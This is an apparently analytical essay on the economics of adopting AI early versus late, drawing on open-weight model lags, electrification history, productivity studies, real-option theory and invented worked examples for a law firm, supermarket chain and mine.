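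### Open-weight models as a second source

Open-weight models protect latecomers against a developer that refuses to sell, because nobody can withdraw a file that thousands of people have already downloaded. But these models trail the best closed ones.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open-weight model's lag from the day a closed model on public sale first reached the same score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier open-weight models had launched between two and six months behind, so these lags are not unusual.

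The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had earlier estimated a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2. That model matched a closed model from February 2026 on narrow tasks, but only one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. If the same is true of other work, open-weight models will lag most on the long, connected tasks that make up a whole job.

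A test by the evaluation company Vals supports the same conclusion. According to Mediafax, a restricted OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives in the harder of two simulated attacks, and an open-weight model from DeepSeek met 21. In some of the tests, DeepSeek's model did as well or slightly better. Each attempt with DeepSeek's model cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for OpenAI's, so many customers might reasonably prefer it.

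The size of the lag also depends on the tests. When Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale in October, the testing company Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, three points below the leading closed model. About a month later, it scored Kimi at 47, 18 points below the new leader, Claude Fable 5.2, at 65. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* explains that the gap grew partly because the new competitor was better and partly because the tests had been revised.

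It is also unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues found that it moves in cycles, growing when a leading company makes an advance and closing as others work out how it was done. Open-weight models have taken half as long to catch up in each new era as in the one before. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that Chinese models could fall nine months behind. The United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad, and developers of closed models are getting better at preventing distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output.

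### A three-month lag at higher speeds

A three-month lag matters more if AI is improving faster. In the table, the lag is assumed to stay at three months, and "today's pace" is 14 points a year, the rate at which the best released models have risen on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Pace of progress | Time the same progress takes at today's pace | Gap on the index |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 3 months | 3.5 points |
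| Twice today's | 6 months | 7 points |
| Ten times today's | 2.5 years | 35 points |

A gap of 7 points is slightly smaller than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI puts at about 8 points. A gap of 35 points is more than twice the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was of doubtful use to engineers, and Claude Opus 4.8. If progress were ten times faster, a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity would amount to five or six years of progress at today's pace.

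If open-weight developers sped up as much as the leaders, the gap would stay at 3.5 points and, at ten times the current pace of progress, the lag would shrink to about nine days. That seems unlikely, because training a leading model now takes about three months, so a follower could not wait to see what worked and then copy it in nine days. The leaders would also be using their best unreleased models for research, which followers would not have. The capability gap would therefore probably widen, even as the lag in days shrank.

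Raschka's figures also measure the lag from the day a closed model went on public sale. If its developer had already used the model internally for three months, a firm relying on open weights would be six months behind that developer rather than three.

How much a lag behind the best models matters depends on the firm's work. A firm that uses AI for its accounts needs a model that does them correctly, and gains little from a better one. Faster progress would even help this firm, since an open-weight model would reach that level sooner. A trading firm or a security company competes directly against people with better models, so it could lose money for as long as the lag lasts.

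### When the supplier becomes a competitor

A firm that plans to buy AI later also assumes that developers will still sell it to firms like theirs. A developer whose AI can do an accountant's job could rent that AI to accountants or sell finished accounts to their clients. Renting brings in money from the whole profession without the developer having to find clients or answer for mistakes. Selling finished accounts could earn more per customer, without giving anyone else direct access to the developer's strongest model.

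That last advantage could become important if developers keep their best models internal because of safety worries. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that one approach under consideration is to offer access through applications for business, science and mathematics without releasing the models' full capabilities. An ordinary firm could then buy the results, but a firm that sold such results itself would have a new competitor with better tools.

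Anthropic already does this on a small scale. Its Claude Security product scans customers' code for weaknesses, and business customers can use Mythos 5.2 through it even if they aren't approved to use the model directly, according to Help Net Security. For a bank, this may be as good as renting Mythos. A company that sells code scanning is in a harder position, because Anthropic competes with it and also decides whether it may use Mythos. Developers still supply such companies, however. OpenAI says security teams at Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, which both sell security products, already use its restricted GPT-6 Cyber model.

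Workplace software is another market that developers are entering. The Information reported that Salesforce employees were worried about Anthropic's "invasion" of Slack, the messaging service Salesforce owns.

Investors have already sold off shares in a firm whose AI supplier became its competitor. In April 2023, the American homework-help company Chegg announced a study assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Two weeks later, its chief executive said that ChatGPT was slowing the growth in new customers, and its shares lost almost half their value in a day. Chegg had access to OpenAI's best model, but its customers could get much the same help from OpenAI directly.

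Buying AI on arrival protects a firm only if customers still need the firm once they can buy AI themselves. They would still need a hotel's rooms or a licensed auditor's signature. They may not need a firm that sells only text or advice, and investing early would not necessarily have saved it.

### What competition among developers changes

A single developer with no close competitors could keep its best model to itself, ration access to it, or use it to take over its customers' markets. Several developers of similar strength would find this much harder. If one stopped selling to accountants and opened its own accounting business, the others could still sell to the accountants.

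The leading AI developers are currently close in capability. Anthropic's own comparison shows Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beating Fable 5.2 on a test of business workflows, by 53.9% to 51.4%, although Fable leads on most of the other tests. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's charts show its new models reaching similar maximum scores to Anthropic's at much lower cost. OpenAI chose which charts to publish, but its choice shows that it is competing on price. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, described "constant leapfrogging" among the laboratories to Axios and said this pressure had helped to drive progress.

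This competition makes it likely that a latecomer could rent very capable AI as long as progress stays near its present pace. It would protect latecomers less if one developer's research accelerated sharply and the others could not keep up, because customers would then have no equal alternative. It also would not help if all the leading developers withheld their models for the same reason. Mills found the same debate about internal use at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a government order could cover every American developer. Open-weight models would still be available, but they would lag further behind if progress were faster.

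Strong competition among AI developers can also hurt some of their customers. Cloutier and colleagues describe investors' fear that cheap open-weight models will turn AI into a commodity and ruin the leading developers' profit margins. If that happened, a latecomer could rent AI at very low prices. But the developers would then earn little from renting out models, so they would have more reason to sell finished work and compete with the firms that had been renting from them.

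## What early investment builds that money cannot quickly replace

A latecomer that rents an excellent model on the day it goes on sale still has to fit it into a business arranged around people. Suppose an insurer keeps its claims records in four incompatible systems, requires two signatures on every payment, and has staff who have never had to judge a machine's work. To benefit much from the model, the insurer would also have to merge the records, rewrite the payment rules and train the staff, which is known as complementary investment. The case for starting early assumes that this work takes much longer than buying the technology.

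### Knowing enough to use outside knowledge

In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), the management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it commercially depends largely on what the firm already knows. A firm's own research therefore produces inventions and also helps it understand other people's inventions better.

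A latecomer can buy some of this knowledge by hiring experts. But Cohen and Levinthal pointed out that a firm also needs people who know its own routines, customers and suppliers, and new hires need time to learn these. They also argued that a firm that stays out of a fast-moving field cannot tell which developments matter, so it expects little from the field and continues to stay out.

Their theory came from industrial research, and AI is easier to absorb than a new branch of chemistry. Staff can give a model instructions in plain English, and mainly have to learn which of their tasks it gets wrong. The trap is probably the greater danger. A manager who tried a chatbot in 2023 and gave up may not know what models can do now, though a few days of testing would fix that.

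### Who earns the profit from an invention

The economist David Teece asked in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) why inventors so often lose out to imitators. The British company EMI developed the CT scanner and began selling it in the United States in 1973, but about eight years later it had left the business, while General Electric was doing well in it. Hospitals needed training and servicing for such a complicated machine, and General Electric already provided both for its X-ray equipment.

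Teece argued that when others can copy an invention, much of the profit goes to the owners of complementary assets, meaning the other things needed to make and sell it. These assets bring an advantage only if they are scarce. Anyone can lease delivery vans, but few companies had technicians across the country who could repair medical scanners.

AI models are fairly easy to imitate, as the short lag of open-weight models behind the leading ones suggests. Much of the profit from AI could therefore go to firms that own licences, customer relationships or buildings, including some that have ignored AI. A port that adopts AI late, for example, still owns its berths. However, AI can make some assets less scarce, as when software became able to do most of the work of a large staff of trained translators. Scarce assets also give a firm no advantage over a competitor that has the same ones. If two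 hospitals serve the same town and only one has reorganised its work around AI, both are safe from competition by the AI developer, but the unprepared one may still lose patients to the other.

### How factories changed after electricity

The best-known evidence that reorganisation takes time comes from factories' switch from steam to electric power. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion to every machine. Managers had to place machines within reach of the shafts and could not easily run only a few at a time.

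Many early electrified factories replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. This saved some energy, but energy was only 0.5–3% of production costs. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, so workers spent less time carrying materials. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, concluded that getting more output from the same capital and labour mattered more than saving energy.

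The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and took roughly another two decades to reach half. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, attributed the delay largely to owners who would not scrap steam- and water-powered plants that still worked. Economists had been wondering why computers had done so little for productivity, and David answered that electricity had once looked just as disappointing.

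*Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) tested this account on individual factories, following 714 cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. After a mill electrified, its output per worker rose by about 10% relative to mills that did not. Electricity probably caused most of this gain, rather than better management at the mills that adopted it first, because Damron compared each mill with its own past and found that a mill's earlier productivity did not predict when it would electrify.

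Mills that relied entirely on electricity produced about 11% more per worker than mills without it. Those that combined it with steam or water produced only about 1% more, a difference that is not statistically distinguishable from zero. This appears to support David strongly, since partial conversion brought almost no benefit, but it is weaker evidence than the 10% figure because it compares different mills. The ones that converted fully may have been better in other ways.

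*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) challenges the idea that factories needed decades to learn how to use electricity. It compares industries that used a lot of power with those that used little, both near hydroelectric plants and far from them. Near the plants, the heavy users were already pulling ahead by 1900, and within ten years of electricity's arrival they had also invested in more equipment and changed their mix of jobs. The national figures rose slowly mainly because most factories had no cheap electricity.

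This weakens the case for investing early in AI. If factories reorganised soon after cheap power reached them, latecomers today might reorganise soon after capable AI goes on sale, and AI needs no new power line to reach them. But "soon" here means within about ten years. Latecomers would probably manage to adapt in that time, but two years might not be enough.

### Who survived electrification

Electricity was much easier to adopt in new factories than in old ones. Of the 136 North Carolina mills that opened after 1919, 117 used it. Of the 19 that did not, three had moved into existing factories and five were in towns where no mill had electricity. Mills that already ran on water were slower to convert than those that ran on steam, because their power cost almost nothing once they had built the waterwheel and dam.

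Newer industrial regions could also overtake older ones. In 1929, purchased electricity supplied 77% of the power in North Carolina's cotton mills, compared with 41% in Massachusetts, where the industry was older. The Massachusetts industry was shrinking while the southern one grew. Electricity can explain only part of this, since southern mills also paid lower wages. Damron also did not track which mills closed.

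The earlier change from water to steam followed a similar pattern. *Gaining Steam* (Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) found that new mills drove the adoption of steam and that few existing mills switched. It also found that many small new mills opened with waterpower even as steam improved, and then became stuck with it. An earlier draft of the paper attributed this mainly to sunk costs, the money that owners had already spent on waterpower and could not recover.

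The results for workers were mixed. Fiszbein and colleagues found that electrification reduced the share of skilled craftsmen and increased the share of low-skill production workers, while total employment grew on average. In the cotton mills, the highest wages rose by about 3–5%, but the lowest did not change.

This history is more encouraging for firms with no old plant to protect than for early investors. A new company that starts in 2028 with nothing to dismantle could overtake an established one that has spent years fitting AI into old procedures. An early investor can also repeat the mistake of the small water-powered mills by building its business around a kind of AI that soon goes out of date.

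### Why productivity can fall before it rises

Complementary investment costs money before it earns any. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, 2021) describes the resulting pattern. When a firm adopts a broadly useful technology, some of its staff spend their time designing new procedures, training colleagues and reorganising data. National statistics count their wages as a cost but mostly do not count what they build as output. Measured productivity therefore falls at first, or grows more slowly than true productivity. Later, what the staff built raises output, and measured productivity grows faster than true productivity because the statistics leave out that earlier work as an input.

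Suppose two firms each have 100 workers, and each worker produces one unit a year. A firm that reorganises around AI has to take ten workers off production for two years, after which it produces 120 units a year.

| Year | Output of a firm that starts in year 1 | Output of a firm that starts in year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 120 | 90 |
| 4 | 120 | 90 |
| 5 | 120 | 120 |
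| Total | 540 | 500 |

The early firm looks like the worse business in year 2, but in year 3 it produces a third more than its competitor. The competitor is only then going through the dip and may have trouble paying for it.

The calculation assumes that the work done in years 1 and 2 is still useful in year 3. If new AI made that work worthless, the early firm would have to start again and would produce 90 units a year until year 5, or 480 in total, 20 fewer than the firm that waited. The value of investing early therefore depends on what the firm builds. Clean records would probably be useful with any model, while elaborate instructions written for one version might be useful for only a few months.

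Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9% above the official level if the statistics had counted the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software. Their theory is that measured productivity dips while firms make such investments and rises later. A manager can use this to defend any failed project by saying that it is still in the dip, so a firm needs some earlier sign of success, such as fewer corrections per hundred claims.

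*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang, Kroff and Brynjolfsson, 2025) provides some direct evidence of a dip after firms adopt AI. In Census Bureau data on American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021, AI reduced productivity and profits in the short run, with the losses concentrated among older businesses. Firms that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster if they survived, but counting only survivors makes early adoption look safer than it was. The technology was also mostly industrial AI that predates today's general-purpose models.

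### Firms that use AI compared with firms that do not

Firms that adopt AI tend to be better firms, but many of them were better before they adopted it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The British data, matched with company accounts, show that larger, more productive and better-paying firms were more likely to use AI, while firms with older directors were less likely to.

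AI can hardly have caused this difference in productivity, because nine in ten of the executives reported no effect. The average reported gain over three years was 0.29%. Even if all of it went to the 69% of firms that used AI, they would have gained an average of only about 0.4% each. The executives may have missed some of the benefit, but a much more likely explanation is that productive firms adopted AI sooner. The survey therefore gives no reason to think that non-users have already fallen far behind because of AI.

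*Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* by Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson (2024) is probably the most careful study of adopters' growth. It used job adverts and employees' CVs to measure how much listed American firms invested in AI staff during the 2010s. Firms that invested one standard deviation more (a typical difference between firms) had roughly 20% more growth in sales over eight years. The growth was concentrated in large firms and seemed to come from new products, since output per worker did not clearly improve.

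To check whether AI caused the growth, the researchers looked at firms that had long recruited from universities that happened to be strong in AI. These firms could hire AI specialists more easily, and they grew faster. This makes a causal effect fairly plausible, although firms with links to such universities may have had other advantages. The result also concerns firms that built their own AI before ChatGPT existed, whereas a firm that rents a finished model today needs far fewer specialists.

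*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 individual developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year. Average output rose from 21 to 44 pull requests a month, but the company met its target only in the tenth month.

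He et al. compared each developer's output with the same person's earlier output and with colleagues' output in the same month, because early adopters of AI had already been far more productive than non-users. Their main estimate is that AI raised output 1.46-fold. Only about 12% of that gain came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use.

Adoption probably caused part of the increase, but how much is uncertain. Two stricter methods give average effects of only about 14% and 18%, and neither figure is clearly different from zero. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. The company was also unusually favourable to AI, with no limit on spending. In addition, a count of pull requests does not measure the value of the new code.

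For a latecomer, the most important question is why the gains grew. If they grew because developers needed months of practice, a firm that starts on arrival will need those months too. Three better models also came out during the study, and if they produced most of the growth, a latecomer could get most of the benefit as soon as it bought access. The study could not separate the two explanations. In one test, an invented release date, in a month with no new model, appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

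Old systems seem to have held the company back, much as old plants held back the mills. Output rose 44% in code collections started since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, a result that could be due to chance. The newer code also used more modern programming languages, so its age may not be the only reason for the larger increase.

### Whether AI can do the catching up

AI that can do most of a firm's mental work should also be able to do most of the mental work of reorganising the firm. It could merge incompatible records, replace old software, write down procedures and train staff. The time early investors spent on these jobs would then be a poor guide to how long a latecomer would need.

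*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), for example, describes how the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, used Claude to translate 535,496 lines of it from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others checked it for faults. At list prices, the AI would have cost about $165,000.

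Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the whole program would have needed about a year to rewrite it in another language, during which they could not have fixed bugs or added features. The company would never have accepted that. Choosing a programming language had been much like building a waterwheel, because both were too expensive to reverse. AI made the change practical by doing the work roughly 33 times as fast as Sumner estimates the engineers would have.

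Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a model that had not yet been released. But the rewritten program works. The rewrite introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed, and Willison notes that Anthropic's coding tool has used the new version since June and that "barely anyone noticed".

The speed depended on automatic tests the team already had, which make over a million separate checks. The tests worked whatever language Bun was written in, so Claude could run them on the new version and keep correcting the code until everything passed. Without them, Claude could have written the code just as fast, but nobody would have known whether to trust it. Sumner also knew the program extremely well, spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, and supervised the work for most of the 11 days.

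Most firms have nothing so precise, though some have a rough equivalent. An insurer that recorded the decision and outcome for each of a million past claims could run a new system on those claims and examine every disagreement. It could probably catch up quickly even if it had never used AI. An insurer that kept only the final payments could not tell whether the new system was right. Even good records help less when a firm wants to change what it does, whereas Bun only had to keep behaving as it did before.

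### What AI would not make much faster

AI can read decades of scanned paperwork in a few days, but it cannot recover facts that nobody wrote down. Suppose a factory has 20 machines that each break down about once every four years. To learn the warning signs from 50 breakdowns, the factory needs ten years of readings from its machines. It might buy data from the manufacturer or run simulations, but neither would fully reflect how its own staff use the machines.

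Trust also takes time, especially when mistakes are rare and expensive. If an AI system makes one serious error in every 10,000 cases and a firm handles 5,000 cases a year, the firm would see one about every two years on average. Testing on old cases can shorten this wait, but only if the firm has kept them. Customers and insurers may still want to see results from real use. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes later reversed did not rise, which is somewhat reassuring, but that measure misses hidden defects and long-term maintenance problems.

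An applicant with good AI could prepare a permit application in an afternoon, but the authority would still have to examine it, and the law may require a period for public objections or a trial in people. Authorities could use AI too, but a latecomer cannot make them do so. Physical plant also takes time to build, because concrete has to set and suppliers have waiting lists. In North Carolina, factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify than those far away. Even a well-run mill far from a plant had to produce its own power or wait for the grid.

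A firm that has never invested in AI may still have permits and buildings, which by Teece's argument protect it, particularly if new competitors would need years to get the same things. But it may lack records of its decisions and experience of AI's mistakes. It can start collecting both cheaply by recording the reasons for its decisions as well as the results, and by trying AI on a small share of real cases while people still make the final decisions.

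A latecomer with enough money could instead buy a competitor that has already done this work, acquiring its records, staff and new procedures at once. But if many unprepared firms tried this after arrival, prices would rise sharply. The buyer would also still have to extend the new procedures to its own departments.

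## How much waiting would cost a firm at different speeds of change

A firm can wait a year before deciding whether to reorganise around AI, and see in the meantime how good the models become and how its competitors fare. Economists call this the option to wait. It can be worth a lot, but it can also lose its value quickly.

### When waiting has value

A firm that invests today gives up the chance to decide later with better information. Dixit and Pindyck (1995), in *The new option view of investment*, explain that this chance has value when the future is uncertain and the firm cannot undo its spending. The usual rule, to invest in anything that should bring in more than it costs, fails under these conditions because it leaves out that value.

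Suppose a firm can spend 100 on a system that will turn out next year to be worth either 150 or 60, with equal probability. Buying it now brings an average gain of 5. If the firm waits a year, it will buy only if the system turns out to be worth 150, for an average gain of 25. Waiting is better by 20 because it avoids a 50% chance of losing 40. The firm should therefore buy now only if a year without the system would cost it more than 20.

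*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the general rule that a firm should invest only if the cost of delay exceeds the chance of a mistake multiplied by its size. The size of the possible success makes no difference. If the good case were worth 250 instead of 150, buying now and waiting would each gain another 50 on average, and waiting would still be better by 20. In simulations in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986), it was often best to wait until the benefits were twice the cost.

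Rapid technical progress is another reason to wait. In an example from One Useful Thing, a spaceship sets out on a 12,000-year voyage to a nearby star, and faster ships launched thousands of years later overtake it. Many firms seem to reason this way about AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 financial executives, mostly in late 2025. Of those whose firms had not invested in AI, 42% said the technology was still too immature.

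However, waiting is useful only if the firm learns something that could change its decision. Bernanke points out that uncertainty should not affect the decision if nothing will reduce it soon. A firm can find out within months whether a new model reads its contracts correctly. But if it waits for experts to agree on whether an intelligence explosion is possible, one may happen before they agree.

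Competitors also reduce the value of waiting. *Strategic investment under uncertainty* describes two simple ways to allow for them. If a firm can predict when competitors will arrive, each year of delay has a known cost. If they could arrive at any time, delay risks a sudden fall in profit. The second case is closer to the situation with AI, since nobody knows when it will be able to do most of a firm's mental work.

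Waiting for good news also works badly if the investment then takes years to complete. In *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, Maoz (2008) finds that uncertainty discourages investment in quick projects, but moderate uncertainty can encourage investment in slow ones. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* reports that, under plausible assumptions, uncertainty makes firms with slow projects invest slightly earlier but build smaller plants.

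*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) also recommends that many firms start early on a small scale. Its model compares full deployment, a pilot and waiting. In one example, today's AI has a value of 1, the firm expects this to rise to 1.8, and full deployment costs 2. If a system installed now would capture only a fifth of the later improvement, full deployment loses 0.098, waiting gains 0.014 and a pilot gains 0.117. If it would capture four-fifths, full deployment is best, with a gain of 0.358. Faster progress can therefore be a reason to delay a large installation while experimenting more.

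Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI and chose these numbers only to illustrate the model. A pilot is also worth its cost only if the staff learn something they can still use with the next AI model, such as how to measure mistakes.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose every firm in an industry spends 100 to make each unit of a product and sells it for 100. Then AI arrives that can do most of the firms' mental work. Firms that have prepared take six months to reorganise, then sell at 80. A latecomer takes three years. Until it has reorganised, it has to match the price of 80 while its own costs are still 100, so it loses 20 a unit for two and a half years, or 50 in total for each unit of yearly output.

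Preparing costs the firm 3 a year for five years, or 15 in total. If this avoids a loss of 50, preparing is worth the cost when the chance of arrival during those five years is above 30%.

But AI might also speed up the latecomer's reorganisation. If it took nine months, the latecomer would be only three months behind and would lose 5. Spending 15 to avoid that loss would not be worthwhile even if arrival were certain.

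| Time the latecomer needs | Time behind prepared rivals | Loss per unit of yearly output | Preparing pays if the chance of arrival is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.5 years | 50 | 30% |
| 2 years | 1.5 years | 30 | 50% |
| 15 months | 9 months | 15 | Never (breaks even at 100%) |
| 9 months | 3 months | 5 | Never |

So the decision depends at least as much on how quickly a latecomer could reorganise as on when AI arrives. A firm that works mainly with software and has good records might reorganise in nine months. One that needs new permits, or has to gather facts that nobody wrote down, might well take three years.

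### How much loss the firm can survive

The latecomer loses 50 only if it lasts long enough to catch up. If it has reserves of only 30 for each unit of yearly output, then at 20 a year they run out two years after arrival, when the firm still has a year of reorganising to do.

If the business would have been worth 100 after catching up, failure would cost far more than the trading losses. Owners who foresaw the failure would do best to close the firm on arrival and keep the reserves. They would lose 100 instead of 50, and preparation would pay if the chance of arrival was above 15%. If AI cut the reorganisation to nine months, the firm could easily cover the loss of 5, and the limit would make no difference.

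A lender who was sure the firm would recover would lend it the missing 20, but few lenders could be sure. *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk* (Gandhi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines American corporate bonds from 2021 to 2024. After the release of ChatGPT, firms whose staff did more work that AI might take over paid more to borrow than otherwise similar firms. The effect was larger for financially weak and labour-intensive firms. On average it was small, at about 8 cents a year on every $100 for a typical difference in exposure, so lenders were not yet treating AI as a threat to most borrowers' survival. They could become much more cautious once prices in an industry started to fall.

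A shortage of cash can justify investing early even without a price war. In the model in *Investment, Uncertainty, and Liquidity* (Boyle and Guthrie, 2001), a firm with unlimited funds should put $100 into a project only once the project is worth $220. A firm with exactly $100 in cash and no way to raise more should invest once the project is worth $141, because a few bad months could leave it unable to invest at all. With $250 in cash, it should invest at $200.

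However, a firm cannot cover losses with money it has already spent on preparation. If the firm with reserves of 30 spent 15 on preparation that turned out to be useless, it would run out of money after nine months of losses instead of eighteen. A weak firm therefore has more reason to prepare, but also more reason to choose cheap measures that are likely to work.

### What the example leaves out

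This calculation's most important omission is what a firm gains from AI before arrival. The executives' answers to Baslandze and colleagues imply that AI raised output per worker by an average of 0.6% in 2025, and they expected 1.8% in 2026. If wages are half of a firm's costs, a gain of 1.8% saves about 0.9 on each unit that costs 100. If that saving recurred every year, the net cost of preparing would fall from 15 to 10.5, and preparing would pay if the chance of arrival were above 21%, rather than 30%. If the latecomer could catch up in nine months, preparing would still not pay unless AI saved more than 2 a year before arrival.

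Preparation may also cost much less than 3 a year. The median firm in the survey planned to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026, which is less than 0.1% of the median revenue of $46 million and about a fortieth of the figure in the example. But that amount is more likely to pay for subscriptions and some training than for a reorganisation, and it probably leaves out most of the staff time.

The example also assumes that preparation works perfectly. If preparation only cut the firm's reorganisation from three years to fifteen months, it would avoid a loss of 35 instead of 50, and would be worth its cost only if the chance were above 43%. It could help even less if new models made part of it useless. But a prepared firm might be able to make the product for less than 80 and earn a profit while others caught up.

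Finally, the example assumes that competitors' behaviour is fixed. If nobody in the industry prepares, nobody can sell at 80 after six months, and a firm that waits loses little unless a new company enters the market. In some economic models, competition removes nearly all the value of waiting, while in others two rivals both delay investing because neither wants to start a race to invest.

### From no acceleration to self-sustaining acceleration

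If AI progress does not accelerate, any singularity may well fall outside a firm's five-year plan. Preparing for it then has to pay for itself through ordinary savings. A firm that waits can copy whatever worked for others, and tools bought early stay useful for longer than they would if progress sped up, so neither choice is very risky.

If progress were fast but steady, AI would take over an industry's mental work gradually. Suppose the prepared firms' price falls by 4 a year for five years, from 100 to 80, and the latecomer's costs follow two and a half years behind. Its total loss is again 50, because the price drop and the delay are the same. But it never loses more than 10 a unit in any year, and reserves of 30 last for more than four years instead of two. Early losses also warn the firm, and it can use the time to catch up faster. A pilot and better records are probably enough preparation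 for this outcome if the firm acts on the first signs of trouble.

Self-sustaining acceleration would bring further price cuts before a latecomer had adjusted to the first. Suppose the price falls to 80 six months after arrival and to 60 eighteen months later. A latecomer whose costs stay at 100 for three years before falling to 80 will by then have lost 70 for each unit it sells per year, and it will still be losing 20 a unit.

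A firm might do better to skip the first reorganisation and start with the later, better AI, which could also do more of the work. This would succeed if the time needed to reorganise shrank as fast as the time between price cuts. Shrinking that fast is plausible for software and records but not for permits or customers' trust, so a firm that depends on permits or trust has the strongest reason to start early.

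### An explosion within months

If AI went from assisting experts to far surpassing them within a few months, most earlier investment in using it would matter very little. Records of past decisions might still help, but experience with the mistakes of older models would be out of date. Even the prepared firms in the example need six months to reorganise, and by then the AI they had planned for would be obsolete.

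Suppose a firm puts the chance of arrival within five years at 40%, including a 15% chance of an explosion that would make its preparation useless. Only the remaining 25% counts towards the 30% it needs in the earlier calculation. The chance of an explosion is therefore a poor reason to train staff to use today's tools, even though people who expect one often urge firms to hurry.

Ownership of scarce things would probably matter much more, by the same logic that Teece applied to complementary assets:

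- **Chips.** Suppose AI can do work worth 100 using computing that costs 1 to provide. If there are too few chips, firms will bid up the price of computing, perhaps to nearly 100, and the owners of the chips will keep most of the gain. This could last until new factories opened, which takes years.
- **AI developers.** A developer's owners would gain most if it were far ahead of the rest, because close competition holds down profits.
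- **Land and minerals.** AI cannot create another site in the middle of a city or another rich deposit of copper, so their owners might keep an advantage for longer than the owners of chips.
- **Licences.** A licence is valuable only as long as the government enforces it and does not issue many more.

A firm's owners could therefore protect themselves against an explosion better by holding shares in such assets than by paying for more office software. This protection is far from complete, because share prices already reflect high hopes for AI, and a government facing such an upheaval might tax the winners heavily or take control of the chips. If humans lost control of AI, a firm's competitive position would no longer matter.

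### A law firm, a supermarket chain and a mine

Baslandze and colleagues found that 66% of firms in high-skill services, such as law firms, had invested in AI by 2025, compared with 55% in low-skill services, such as shops, and 48% in manufacturing, construction and mining combined. Investment was roughly in line with how much of each group's work involves handling information, but what a firm could lose by waiting also depends on its profit margin and what it owns.

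The figures in this table are invented. Each firm starts with sales of 100 a year. Competitors' use of AI then lowers the market price, while the unprepared firm's sales volume and costs stay the same.

| Firm | Yearly profit before arrival | Fall in price | Yearly result if unprepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm | 30 | 40 | Loss of 10 |
| Supermarket chain | 3 | 4 | Loss of 1 |
| Mine with a rich deposit | 30 | 5 | Profit of 25 |

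The law firm has the most to lose because nearly all its costs are for mental work. If it charges by the hour, even successful use of AI cuts its income until it changes how it bills. It can prepare cheaply by trying AI on closed cases and recording where lawyers had to correct it. With steady progress or self-sustaining acceleration, this preparation could decide whether the firm keeps its clients. In an explosion, its main protection would be the rule that only licensed lawyers may do certain work, but rival law firms would have the same protection, and many clients might take their other legal work straight to an AI developer.

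AI would affect a smaller share of the supermarket's costs, since people or robots still have to move the food. But the chain makes a profit of 3 on sales of 100, so a competitor that saves a little on ordering, waste and delivery routes can push it into a loss. The chain therefore has good reason to prepare for steady progress, above all by keeping accurate stock records. In an intelligence explosion, its shops and warehouses would keep some value, because a competitor with much better software would still need somewhere to store and sell food.

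The mine can wait longest. It sells at a world price, and its deposit makes it cheaper to run than most other mines, so it stays profitable even if it adopts AI years late. An explosion might even help it, if a rush to build chip factories, power stations and robots raised the price of metals. A mine with a poor deposit and a profit of only 3 would lose 2 a year after the same fall of 5 in the price, so it would have to prepare as carefully as the supermarket.

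## What it would mean for unprepared countries

When an unprepared firm fails, its customers can go elsewhere and its staff can look for other jobs. When a country falls behind, most of its people stay and have to live with the result. Their incomes can lag, so that they can afford less than people elsewhere. The country can also become weaker in military and cyber power, so that other states can threaten it. If it loses bargaining power over access to AI, it has to accept whatever terms the owners of the best models and chips offer.

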